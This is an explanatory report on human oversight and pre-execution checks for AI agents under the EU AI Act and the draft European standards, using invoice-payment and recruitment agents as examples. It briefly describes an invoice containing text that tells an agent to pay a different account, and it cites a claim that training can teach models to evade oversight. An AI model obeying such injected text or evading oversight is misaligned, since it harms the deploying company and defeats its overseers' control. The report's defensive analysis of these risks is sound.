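# Human oversight and pre-execution control in AI regulations and technical standards

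## What the rules mean by oversight, a check before action, and proof

Lawmakers and standards bodies want artificial intelligence (AI) systems to have two safeguards, human oversight and pre-execution control. Human oversight means that a person can understand, monitor, correct or stop an AI system. Pre-execution control checks some of the system's actions before they take effect. Many rules also require records so that someone outside the organisation can confirm that the safeguards worked.

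The subject has become more pressing with the spread of AI agents, which use outside tools to plan and carry out several steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. An agent can make a mistaken payment itself, whereas a chatbot's mistake is text that someone may or may not act on. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, in public repositories for just one protocol that connects AI models to outside software.

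### One tool call

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual work of an agent that handles a company's invoices: it extracts figures from a PDF, compares them with the purchase order, routes the invoice for approval and triggers the payment. Suppose the agent has reached the last step and is about to send €18,000 to a supplier.

A tool call is a request by an agent to outside software, whether to send an email, change a file or make a payment. For a payment, the AI model produces structured text that names a tool (the bank's payment interface) and fills in the payee, the amount and the date. An ordinary program around the model reads that text and sends the request to the bank, and no money moves until it does. The bank's answer then goes back to the model as input for its next step.

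A rule can bite at five points around this call:

- Before the system is on sale, its maker decides whether the product can pause for a person at all, whether it has a stop control, and what it records. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, calls this company the provider: whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name.
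- Before deployment, the company with the invoices decides which bank accounts the agent can reach, up to what sum, and which employee watches it. This company is the deployer: whoever uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for private purposes.
- Just before the action, software or an employee can refuse the €18,000.
- During the action, somebody can halt it. A single transfer is over in a moment, but a run of three hundred payments lasts long enough for a supervisor to stop it at the fortieth.
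- Afterwards, the company can try to recall the money, an auditor can read the records, and an authority can impose a fine.

The moment at which a rule applies limits what it can achieve. A duty on the provider reaches every customer at once, but the provider doesn't know about this supplier. A check just before the call can use the actual payee and sum. Surapani and colleagues base their analysis on that moment, following an old principle of computer security called complete mediation, which requires testing every access when it happens rather than relying on what a credential issued at the start permits. A valid credential shows that the request came from the company's agent (authentication), but not that the company allows the agent to pay this supplier this sum for this task (authorisation).

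### Oversight, checks and records are separate things

Human oversight means arrangements that let a person understand, watch, correct or stop an AI system. An intervention occurs when a person disregards, overrides, reverses or stops what the system does, and good oversight can go months without one.

A pre-execution check is any test that a proposed action must pass before it takes effect. The check is an approval gate if a person decides whether the action goes ahead, and an automatic limit if software alone applies it, as with a maximum payment. Both need an enforcement point, which is the component outside the AI model that lets a tool call through or blocks it. It has to be outside the model because the model reads material from strangers, and an invoice, for example, can contain text telling the agent to pay a different account. That text could override a limit that exists only as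 an instruction to the model.

Enforcement is auditable if it leaves records that let an outsider establish which check took place, who or what applied it, and what the result was.

It is easy to have one of these without the others, as four common safeguards show.

| Safeguard | Lets a person intervene? | Tests the action first? | Leaves proof of a check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop button | Yes | No | No, since there was no check |
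| Maximum payment | No | Yes | Only if the system records each result |
| Approval by a clerk | Yes | Yes | Only if the record ties the clerk to the decision |
| Activity log | No | No | No, only of what the agent did |

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the AI Act's provision on human oversight, includes a stop button among the means an overseer should have. A company could install one and still let every payment leave unexamined. A €10,000 limit, by contrast, checks the amount of every payment before it leaves. It blocks an €18,000 payment at three in the morning when nobody is awake, which is why financial regulators favour limits of this kind for automated trading, but it also allows a €9,900 payment to a fraudster.

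Logs are easy to overrate as a safeguard. A log may show that €18,000 left the account at 14:02 without showing whether a limit applied, whether anyone approved the payment, or whether the system had refused three earlier attempts. Surapani and colleagues list what a system should be able to establish about an agent's call: whose authority the agent used, for what task, through which chain of delegation, on which endpoint, under what constraints and with what evidence. An ordinary activity log covers the endpoint and perhaps the task. The enforcement point has to record the rest when it makes the decision.

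### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Three common terms describe a person's role in overseeing an AI system. A human in the loop approves each action. A human on the loop watches the system and can step in. A human in command sets the limits within which the system works.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) gives the clearest account of the difference between a person in the loop and a person on the loop. It defines both by what would happen without the person, rather than by the spatial metaphor. If the process could produce no effective output, the person is in the loop and acts as a gate. If the output would appear anyway, but the person could prevent or change it, the person is on the loop and acts as a switch.

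Their test separates arrangements that look nearly identical on a screen. In one version of the invoice system, a clerk must press "approve" before a payment leaves. In another, the payment leaves automatically after ten minutes unless the clerk objects. If the clerk is ill, no payments leave under the first version, while all of them leave under the second. Baum and Laux argue that the clerk's role differs in kind between the two, and this seems right, although a well-known scale of automation levels, published by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens in 2000, puts them on neighbouring steps, as though they differed only slightly in degree. The ten-minute window is therefore oversight before the action takes effect, but it is not an approval gate, because the payment goes through if the clerk does nothing.

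Baum and Laux group a review with live monitoring if the person can act before the particular output takes effect, even if the review is delayed. A manager who reviews the day's payments each evening before the bank receives them meets this test because she can still stop any of them. A manager who reads the log every Friday can change next week's settings but cannot stop a payment that left on Tuesday.

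Their taxonomy has no "in command" category, but it has a similar one called "anticipatory", in which a person sets limits on authority in advance, inspects how the system behaves, and revises the limits. (Limits that nobody can revise are part of the design rather than a form of oversight.) They suggest that this may remain workable for agents that operate too fast and at too large a scale for live supervision. This is an argument rather than a finding, and limits set in advance only cover problems that somebody foresaw.

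One employee can hold all three positions at once. The head of accounts might approve every payment above €10,000, monitor the smaller ones on a dashboard, and have chosen the €10,000 threshold. Whether there is a human in the loop therefore depends on which decision is at issue.

Published texts do not use the phrases consistently. A European Commission expert group defined all three in its 2019 ethics guidelines, and *Human Agency and Oversight* reproduces the wording. "In the loop" is the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle, which "in many cases is neither possible nor desirable". This is weaker than a required approval, since even the clerk with the ten-minute window has the capability to intervene. "On the loop" covers intervention in the design cycle as well as monitoring, and "in command" extends to the system's wider economic and social effects and to deciding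 when and how to use it. Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, a law firm's summary, presents the three as degrees of oversight.

Newer papers still differ on what "human in the loop" means. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses the term for systems in which the AI drives the decisions and people step in selectively. It uses "AI in the loop" where a person keeps the final decision, which is almost the reverse of common usage. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) groups "in the loop" and "on the loop" together as real-time oversight, then extends the loop to the whole life of a system, from requirements to governance. A contract that requires "a human in the loop" therefore guarantees fairly little unless it also describes what the person does.

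Whether an approver counts as an overseer is also disputed. Baum and Laux argue that approving decisions does not by itself make someone an overseer. They define an overseer as someone prepared and placed to monitor consciously and to intervene so as to reduce risk substantially, and a person who clicks "approve" on everything does none of that. Their concern is sound, because people tend to rely too much on automated suggestions, a tendency known as automation bias. But their conclusion that an overseer always stands outside the decision chain fits the law less well. The AI Act's article on human oversight requires, with some exceptions, that two competent people confirm a biometric identification before the deployer acts on it, which is an approval gate. It is safer to treat a gate as one possible form of oversight, and to ask separately whether the person at the gate has the time, information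 and authority to refuse.

### Five kinds of text, and what happens to those who ignore them

The requirement that "a person must be able to stop the system" is legally binding if it appears in a statute, but not if it appears only in good-practice guidance.

Everyone within the scope of a binding law must follow it, and an authority can punish breaches. Under *Article 99* of the AI Act, providers and deployers who neglect their duties face fines of up to €15 million or, for companies, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. The duty of human oversight covers high-risk systems, the categories for which the Act sets its strictest requirements. It does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under EU safety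 law. Before the relevant date, a company cannot be fined under the Act for ignoring the duty.

A harmonised standard is a European standard requested by the European Commission. Following it gives a presumption of conformity with the law, but only once its reference is published in the EU's Official Journal. The European Ombudsman traces this arrangement to 1985, when EU legislation began to confine itself to "essential requirements" and leave technical detail to standards. The AI Act follows the same pattern. The OECD's *Making digital regulation work* (2025) describes the Act's high-risk requirements as deliberately abstract, with standards to make them more prescriptive. If a provider follows such a standard, the authorities carry the burden of disproving conformity, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Harmonised standards are voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow one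 has to make its own case that people can oversee its system "effectively".

A certifiable management standard describes how an organisation should run its processes, including who is responsible, which risks to review and how to correct faults. An outside auditor can certify the result. The main example for AI is ISO/IEC 42001. An organisation that ignores it gets no certificate and may lose a customer who wanted one. The certificate covers the organisation, so it is weak evidence that the €18,000 passed a check. It also doesn't establish compliance with the AI Act in Europe, because the Commission considers the standard's goals and definitions out of line with the quality management system that the Act requires, and has requested a separate standard.

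A voluntary framework collects recommended practices. Examples include the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, and Singapore's framework for agents. Ignoring a framework does not in itself lead to a fine, but a customer can write it into a contract, and a court may look to it when deciding what reasonable care would have been.

A technical specification states how software must behave in enough detail to build and test it, down to the format of a request or the fields of a record. The usual consequence of departing from one is that the product won't work with other products, but a specification can also acquire legal weight. *Article 41* of the AI Act allows the European Commission, under certain conditions, to adopt its own common specifications for the high-risk requirements.

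### The five questions

Texts this different need common questions, and five of them do most of the work.

1. Who must act? The provider can build a stop control, but only the deployer can put a trained person next to it.
2. At what moment? The possibilities are the five points around the tool call, from before sale to after the action.
3. By what mechanism? A rule may demand an approval gate, an automatic limit, a power to intervene, or merely "appropriate measures".
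4. With what proof? The strictest answer is a record that lets an outsider reconstruct the check. The weakest is a written policy saying that checks take place.
5. Under what sanction? It may be a fine, a lost presumption, a lost certificate, or nothing.

The answers depend more on what the agent does than on how its maker built it. Nannini and colleagues note that the AI Act does not define "agent", and they find that three things determine which rules apply: the domain, the type of external action, and whose rights the action affects. An agent that emails rejections to job applicants triggers the Act's high-risk rules for recruitment and the EU's data protection law on automated decisions. The invoice agent, which may run on the same model with the same tool-calling code, normally triggers neither, although its next call may involve much more money than a recruiter handles.

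## The EU AI Act: the power to intervene in high-risk systems

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that a person be able to intervene in a high-risk system, such as a recruitment agent that sends rejections to job applicants. It does not require a person to approve an output before it takes effect, except for one kind of biometric system.

Article 14's wording is broader than a requirement for a human reviewer and, in one respect, weaker, though having a reviewer may well be a good idea. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on the European Commission's Futurium forum, observes that much of the discussion of the article focuses on the presence of a reviewer.

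### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The first paragraph, in the consolidated text that the European Commission publishes, requires high-risk systems, including their interfaces, to be designed and developed so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Testing a system before launch is therefore not enough, and neither is a dashboard that shows problems nobody can act on. Article 16(a), which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces, places this duty on providers by making them responsible for meeting all the technical requirements in that part of the Act.

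Under the second paragraph, the purpose of human oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. This covers risks from foreseeable misuse as well as normal use, particularly those that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. For the recruitment agent, the relevant risk is discrimination rather than a poor choice of salespeople.

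Under the third paragraph, oversight measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider of the recruitment agent might design it to hold every rejection until a recruiter releases it, or might state in the instructions that a recruiter should review a sample each day. The reference to autonomy suggests stricter measures for agents, but the paragraph does not set the level of autonomy at which a daily sample is no longer enough.

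The fourth paragraph has the detail. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the people overseeing it are able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, particularly where the system makes recommendations for people to decide on;
- (c) interpret its output correctly;
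- (d) decide in any particular situation not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

These are abilities, and nothing in the list says that a rejection has to wait for a recruiter.

Point (d) can still imply that a system must wait before it acts. A recruiter can disregard a ranking of candidates because it has no effect until somebody uses it. But once the agent has sent a rejection email, she can no longer disregard it, and reversing it may mean no more than apologizing and reopening the application. To give her real power over the email, the system may have to hold it for a while before sending it.

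Nannini and colleagues reach a similar result through risk management. They read Article 14(4) as requiring human intervention before a decision only where the risk would otherwise be unacceptable. They say that later review may not be enough for irreversible actions, such as emails to third parties, financial transactions and changes to live databases. This is probably the best reading of Article 14(4), but it means that the provider, who carries out the risk assessment, also makes the first decision on whether human approval is needed.

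Point (e) raises a separate difficulty because stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done, whereas a machine tool is usually safe once it is off. Suppose a recruiter notices that the agent marks down career breaks and stops it after it has rejected 200 of 500 applicants. The other 300 are safe for now, but the 200 rejections stand. The stop control therefore needs a record of the agent's actions and some way of undoing them.

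### What the deployer has to do

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Authority is probably the hardest of these to supply. A junior recruiter who has to justify every override to a manager in a hurry has authority formally but not in practice. Nannini and colleagues cite the legal scholar Fink's warning that an overseer can become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures she could not realistically have prevented. Article 26 makes the employer responsible for giving her a workable job, but leaves the employer free to organise the work and sets no limit on how many systems or decisions one person may oversee.

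The duty to suspend use goes further than Article 14(4), which provides a power to stop the system but no obligation to use it. If a deployer has reason to consider that the system may present a risk even when used according to its instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. A suspicion about the system as a whole triggers the duty to suspend, so the duty does not replace checks on individual actions. Financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that apply to them under EU financial law.

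The Act relies on automatic logs for proof. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events throughout its lifetime. According to Prighter's reprint of the high-risk rules, *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49)*, those events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor the product after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer, respectively, to keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, normally at least six months. Each has to keep only the logs under its control, so the employer may hold very few if the recruitment agent runs on the provider's servers.

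The stated purposes of logging under Article 12 do not include showing that a person examined a particular decision. Logs for remote biometric identification, however, must identify the people who verified the result, according to *Article 12 record keeping*, a copy of the provision. On the wording alone, a recruitment system's logs could satisfy Article 12 without any record of the recruiter.

### Biometric identification: where someone must decide first

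Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance, typically by comparing faces on camera with a database. The Act does require decisions in advance for this use, though each rule allows exceptions.

| Provision | What needs a decision | Who decides | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14(5) | Any action by the deployer based on a match | Two competent people, who verify it separately | Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate |
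| Article 5(3) | Police use of live identification in publicly accessible spaces | A court or independent administrative authority | In urgent cases police may start first and request authorisation within 24 hours |
| Article 26(10) | Use of identification after the event in a targeted search for a suspect or convicted person | A court, or an administrative authority subject to judicial review | The request may follow within 48 hours; no authorisation for a first identification based on objective, verifiable facts linked to the offence |

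Nannini and colleagues call the two-person rule in Article 14(5) absolute, which overlooks its exception. Police forces and border agencies are the obvious users of such systems, so a country that makes full use of the exception can remove much of the rule's effect.

Under the two authorisation rules, a judge permits a use of the system, which may include comparing thousands of faces. The time limits apply to the request, not the decision, so police who ask in the 47th hour meet the deadline in Article 26(10) even if the answer takes another week. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data linked to that use. Both articles also prohibit basing a decision that harms someone's legal position solely on the system's output.

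These provisions are the best evidence that the general rule does not require approval of each output. Article 14(5) applies "in addition" to the other oversight measures and expressly prohibits action without confirmation. If paragraph 4 already required such approval, most of paragraph 5 would be redundant.

### Fines, and when the duties start

Neglecting Article 14 or Article 26 can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, even if nobody was harmed. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two figures. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (the Digital Omnibus on AI) extended that relief to "small mid-caps", the next size up, so a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million faces at most €3 million. Using live biometric identification without the authorisation required by Article 5 is a prohibited practice, and Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation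 (EU) 2024/1689)* gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of turnover. Misleading an authority can bring a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1%.

The same regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), changed who enforces the rules for many agents. The Commission's AI Office now has exclusive competence over providers that build systems on their own general-purpose models. The exceptions include products under EU safety law, critical infrastructure, and systems provided by financial institutions or law enforcement authorities. If the company that trained the model also sells the recruitment agent, it will answer to the AI Office, which can inspect its premises and impose penalty payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. The employer using the agent still answers to its national authority.

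The general oversight duties do not apply yet. The Omnibus moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. In the recitals to the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council attribute the unexpectedly heavy compliance burden partly to late standards and partly to national authorities that were not ready. Article 5(3) already applies, because the Act's prohibitions and the conditions attached to them have applied since 2 February 2025.

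The delay also exempts more systems, at least for a time. In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act, a transitional rule applies the Act to systems already on the market before the relevant date only once their design changes significantly. A recruitment agent that goes on sale in November 2027 therefore does not have to meet Article 14 until its maker significantly changes its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

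The regulation moved machinery to a part of Annex I where Article 14 does not apply directly. For products still directly covered, such as medical devices, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where it will limit the Act's requirements, including those on oversight, because product law already gives equal or better protection. The regulation did not change the wording of Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26.

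### Adding a person does not change the category

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, a provider cannot avoid Article 14 by having a person make the final decision. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which human sign-off doesn't change. The agent is still a recruitment system even if a recruiter signs every rejection it drafts.

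The Act exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural task, prepare material for someone else's assessment or improve work a person has already completed. The European Commission accepts that the type and degree of human involvement can help show that a task is of this kind. But a provider cannot obtain the exemption simply by requiring human involvement, and systems that profile people never qualify.

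In the draft, the European Commission treats AI components that together serve a high-risk purpose as one system, and it explicitly includes agentic systems that coordinate through linked actions. A provider therefore can't split the recruitment agent into a CV reader, a scorer and an email writer and claim that each is harmless. Components that are genuinely separable and do not materially influence the decision can still qualify for the exemption.

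General-purpose agents raise a further problem because their makers often sell them for all kinds of office work. In the European Commission's view, if the sales material presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the rest of the marketing suggests otherwise. If the maker has properly excluded recruitment but an employer uses the agent to screen CVs anyway, the employer can become the provider and take on the provider's obligations under Article 14, even if it believes it has only written a new prompt.

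The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines were still a draft in July 2026. The European Commission's summary page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, gives 23 July as the end of the consultation, with formal adoption to follow. Guidance on Article 14 is further behind. In the May draft, the Commission only promised separate guidelines on the high-risk requirements, and the Digital Omnibus widened that task to include the deployer's duties in Article 26. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has a guide devoted to Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*.

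### Does Article 14 fit agents?

Nannini and colleagues think the Act deliberately leaves agents undefined because it regulates AI systems whatever their architecture. They argue that an agent meets every element of the Act's definition of an AI system, which covers "varying levels of autonomy" and outputs that influence physical or virtual environments. They are surely right, so Article 14 applies to high-risk agents. It is harder to say whether the oversight described there can work for software that takes hundreds of small steps an hour.

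Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that in its usual form it can't. The models of oversight on which laws like the AI Act rely, with a person in or on the loop, come from systems that have identifiable points at which someone can intervene. Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. If she approves each message, she might as well write them herself. If she looks only at the overall pattern, she may find out too late that the agent has been declining students' requests for supervision, each time for a defensible reason. (Such an agent would not normally be high-risk, but a recruitment agent could go wrong in the same way.)

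Nannini and colleagues make a related criticism of a draft international guidance standard, ISO/IEC DIS 42105, which they say presupposes a bounded system presenting discrete outputs to a human reviewer. They do not make this criticism of Article 14, and it applies there only partly. Points (c) and (d) refer to the system's "output", and the warning about automation bias particularly concerns recommendation tools. But points (a) and (e) concern the system's operation, which can be a continuous stream of actions, and the first paragraph refers to the whole period of use. The wording covers agents well enough, but it gives very little help in deciding how often a person should check the system or what they should look at.

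#### Oversight in advance

Baum and colleagues propose a remedy that builds on the "anticipatory" category in Baum and Laux's taxonomy. Besides setting limits in advance, the person responsible writes down the values the agent should respect and when it must hand a matter back. For the recruitment agent, this might mean banning career breaks as a criterion, requiring handover of borderline candidates, and reviewing rejections by age and sex every week.

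They map the scheme onto Article 14(4). The ability to inspect the agent's conduct corresponds to point (a), and rules that people can state and read help with (c). The ability to revise the rules, combined with tripwires and handovers, serves (d) and (e). The mapping omits point (b), on automation bias. This omission matters because someone who reads weekly summaries of an agent that is usually right may well rely on it too much.

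Point (d) is the hardest requirement to meet with limits set in advance, because the overseer must be able to override or reverse an output "in any particular situation". Improving a rule for future cases does not help an applicant whom the agent has already rejected. Limits set in advance can therefore satisfy Article 14 only if they are combined with some means of intervening in individual cases. Baum and colleagues likewise present the two as complements, with the handover conditions meant to determine when a person steps in.

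The roles of provider and deployer are less clearly divided than the mapping suggests. The mapping assumes that the deployer will normally write the rules as part of its duties under Article 26. But that article refers to implementing the oversight measures that the provider has indicated, so the deployer depends on a product that can accept and enforce such rules. The mapping also leaves open whether writing extensive rules could count as a "substantial modification", which would turn the deployer into a provider.

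Although they offer a route to compliance, they conclude that the record of deployed agents suggests present systems don't meet the conditions for anticipatory oversight. If such oversight is necessary, they argue, companies should postpone high-risk deployments until systems meet those conditions. The Act contains no such moratorium, but it will have much the same effect from December 2027, when providers can no longer lawfully sell a new high-risk agent in the EU if nobody can effectively oversee it.

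#### Evidence for each action

Other writers think oversight should apply to each individual action. In a forum post, *Article 14 at runtime*, Sirkkavaara (2026) gives the example of an agent with permission to read, export and delete data. Each call looks harmless in a test before launch, but making the calls in sequence is a well-known way to steal data. Sirkkavaara concludes that the system must permit each consequential action, deny it or send it to a person, and record the reason. The post also links to an open-source tool for this purpose.

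A commenter, Remy Wehrung, replied that the first question is why anyone gave the agent all three permissions, and that society doesn't regulate banks by reviewing every keystroke of every employee. Sirkkavaara answered that banks do score every transaction in real time and send a small fraction to people for review. This is a good answer on the engineering, and it shows that checking every action doesn't require a human to approve every action.

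The post overstates what the law requires. It says that Article 14 obliges deployers, but that article sets design requirements for providers, while deployers' duties are in Article 26. Article 12, not Article 14, covers records. It requires traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, and the records must identify the human verifier only for biometric systems.

Nannini and colleagues go nearly as far, arguing that Article 14 requires oversight to take place in use, not just to exist in the design, and that a provider can't show this without continuous, action-level records of people exercising authority. But Article 14(1) requires systems to be designed so that people *can* oversee them effectively. Ensuring that they do is mainly the deployer's responsibility. Nannini and colleagues also describe the essential requirements as already binding, which the dates in the Digital Omnibus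 rule out.

Nannini and colleagues make a stronger argument about the agent's own behaviour. An agent may accumulate memories or find new ways to combine its tools, and so drift from what the provider assessed before sale. They conclude that if the provider cannot trace that drift, the system cannot meet the requirements on oversight, logging and robustness. This has a firm basis in the Act, because Article 12 lists identifying substantial modifications among the purposes of logging. Nannini and colleagues add that training can teach a model to evade oversight even when its instructions forbid it, which is another reason to keep the enforcement point outside the model.

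A requirement to record what the human did is harder to derive from the Act, but such records would be more useful in a dispute. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a conference paper, argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are insufficient under Article 12 for work that people and AI share, because many failures arise from how work is delegated and how people oversee it. The forum post on human approval considers what a hospital could prove six months after a clinician overrode an AI recommendation, including what the clinician saw, which model version produced the recommendation and what confidence score was on the screen. Six months is also the Act's normal minimum for keeping logs. A provider that records only what the system did can cite the wording of Article 12 in its defence, but it will struggle to show that anyone could oversee the system effectively.

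## The European draft standards on human oversight and logging

Providers that must show people can oversee their systems effectively will eventually have European standards to follow. The drafts on human oversight and logging went out for public comment only in 2026, and neither has legal force yet. They turn the Act's broad language into things a tester can measure, such as whether an overseer can act before a particular harm occurs.

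### Where each document stands

*Standard Setting*, a guide on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the steps towards a harmonised standard: a request from the Commission, drafting, public enquiry, a vote, publication and citation in the Official Journal. A standard brings the presumption of conformity only once it has been cited there. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, drafts the standards for the AI Act.

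EN 18286, on quality management, is the first AI Act standard to be adopted and cited. Digital Policy Alert (2026), a tracker of digital regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its citation to 14 October. The standard changes very little for human oversight so far, although CEN-CENELEC wrote in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* that "This standard changes everything". It mainly supports Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system. The enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), covers topics including management responsibility, suppliers, changes to the system and incident reporting. Doing all of this well would not ensure that a person could reach a system's stop button in time.

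The letters "pr" mark a European draft.

| Document | Subject | Stage | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | In the Official Journal since 14 October 2026 | Presumption of conformity, chiefly with Article 17 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Enquiry in summer and autumn 2026 | None yet |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Enquiry from 28 May 2026 | None yet |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Enquiry draft of May 2026 | None yet |
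| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Enquiry draft of May 2026 | None yet |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging | Final draft in June 2026; European adoption under way | Voluntary, but prEN 18229-1 relies on it |
| ISO/IEC 42105 | Human oversight | Draft of November 2025 | Guidance only |

None of the four European drafts appears to have gone to a formal vote by early December 2026. The catalogue entry for the logging draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), gives a publication date of 30 May 2027, a year after the enquiry began. The oversight draft is about two months behind. BSI, the British standards body, issued its copy, *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 30 July. If that draft also takes a year to be published, and the Commission then takes three months to cite it, as it did with EN 18286, citation would come around the end of October 2027, about a month before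 the oversight duty for recruitment systems starts on 2 December 2027. If the oversight draft instead went from enquiry to citation in about a year, as EN 18286 did, it would be cited in summer 2027. These are rough extrapolations from very few cases, but a failed vote would probably delay the standard until after the duty starts.

Older guides can give outdated part numbers for EN 18229. In February 2026, *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems*, from the German electrical engineering association VDE, still described a single EN 18229-1 covering logging, transparency and human oversight. By May, Part 1 covered only logging, and oversight later appeared as Part 3. The risk management draft of May 2026 still refers to Part 1 by its old title.

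### From a risk to a control: prEN 18229-3

DIN, the German standards body, charges at least €105.20 for the oversight draft, but the contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is free. Its headings suggest the order in which a provider would work:

1. Identify the risk scenarios, meaning the ways in which use of the system could lead to harm.
2. Establish the reaction timeframe. The natural reading is the time a person has to act before the harm occurs.
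3. Select oversight measures and document the choice.
4. Deal separately with cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible.
5. Consider overload and conflict, and review who oversees what.

The measures fall into three categories. Going by their names, retrospective review means examining what the system has already done, alert-triggered intervention means a person steps in after a warning, and continuous monitoring means a person watches the system while it runs.

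An overseer also needs working controls. The draft has separate clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing outputs and on bringing the system to a safe state, which follow points (d) and (e) of Article 14(4). A recruiter might override a proposed rejection by inviting the applicant instead. A safe state might mean that the agent stops without leaving half a batch of emails in an unknown condition. The draft has no separate heading for the overseer's power under the Act to decide not to use the system at all.

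A tester can try each of these controls on a prepared case to see whether it works, and can measure how long an overseer takes to react. This is an advantage over a plain checklist. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that a checklist based on Article 14 could grow without limit, from the skills an overseer needs to the maximum length of an oversight task, and might still do little to reduce risk. The oversight draft also has a clause on testing for automation bias.

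None of the three categories is called prior approval. The closest heading concerns remote biometric identification, where the draft provides for "technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs". That matches the Act's two-person rule for this use. Still, a heading is weak evidence of what a clause contains, and only the paid text can settle several points:

- whether an approval gate can count as one of the three categories, perhaps as a form of continuous monitoring;
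- what a provider must do when real-time intervention is infeasible, which could be anything from adding an automatic limit to writing down the reason;
- whether the draft sets any reaction times itself or leaves them all to the provider;
- how much residual risk a provider may leave to measures that the deployer has to carry out.

The infeasibility clause can't be long, because it starts on the same page as the clauses on reaction time and choice of measures, and the next clause starts one page later.

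Public comments don't yet help answer these questions. The British comment page, BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, shows a count of four comments but not the comments themselves. BSI counts nine comments on the logging draft. The German comment period on the oversight draft ended on 7 October, according to DIN.

Access to these texts is in dispute. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission was neglecting transparency and that a few large companies dominated the drafting. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes and working documents. The Commission replied that standardisation is a private activity whose technical content it cannot dictate, as long as the result meets the legal requirements. The Commission reviews each finished standard before citing it, and in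 February 2025 about a dozen officials went through all the AI drafts. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* records that the Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. The Ombudsman published *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) two days later.

If the final infeasibility clause allowed a provider to declare human intervention infeasible and do nothing else, the Commission could find in its review that the standard falls short of Article 14 and refuse to cite it.

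### A harm in two seconds and a harm in two days

Suppose the recruitment agent can cause two kinds of harm. It might email one applicant's medical certificate to another applicant, who receives it two seconds later. Or it might rank candidates lower for career breaks, which harms them when the employer fills the interview places two days later.

A person can prevent the harm only if

time to notice + time to decide + time for the intervention to work < time until the harm.

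The times below are assumptions for the sake of the example, not figures from the draft.

| Measure | Notice | Decide | Take effect | Total | In time for 2 seconds? | In time for 2 days? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring | 10 seconds | 20 seconds | 1 second | 31 seconds | No | Yes |
| Alert-triggered intervention | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 1 second | About 10 minutes | No | Yes |
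| Retrospective review, daily | Up to 24 hours | 3 hours | 1 hour | Up to 28 hours | No | Yes |
| Retrospective review, weekly | Up to 168 hours | 3 hours | 1 hour | Up to 172 hours | No | Not reliably |

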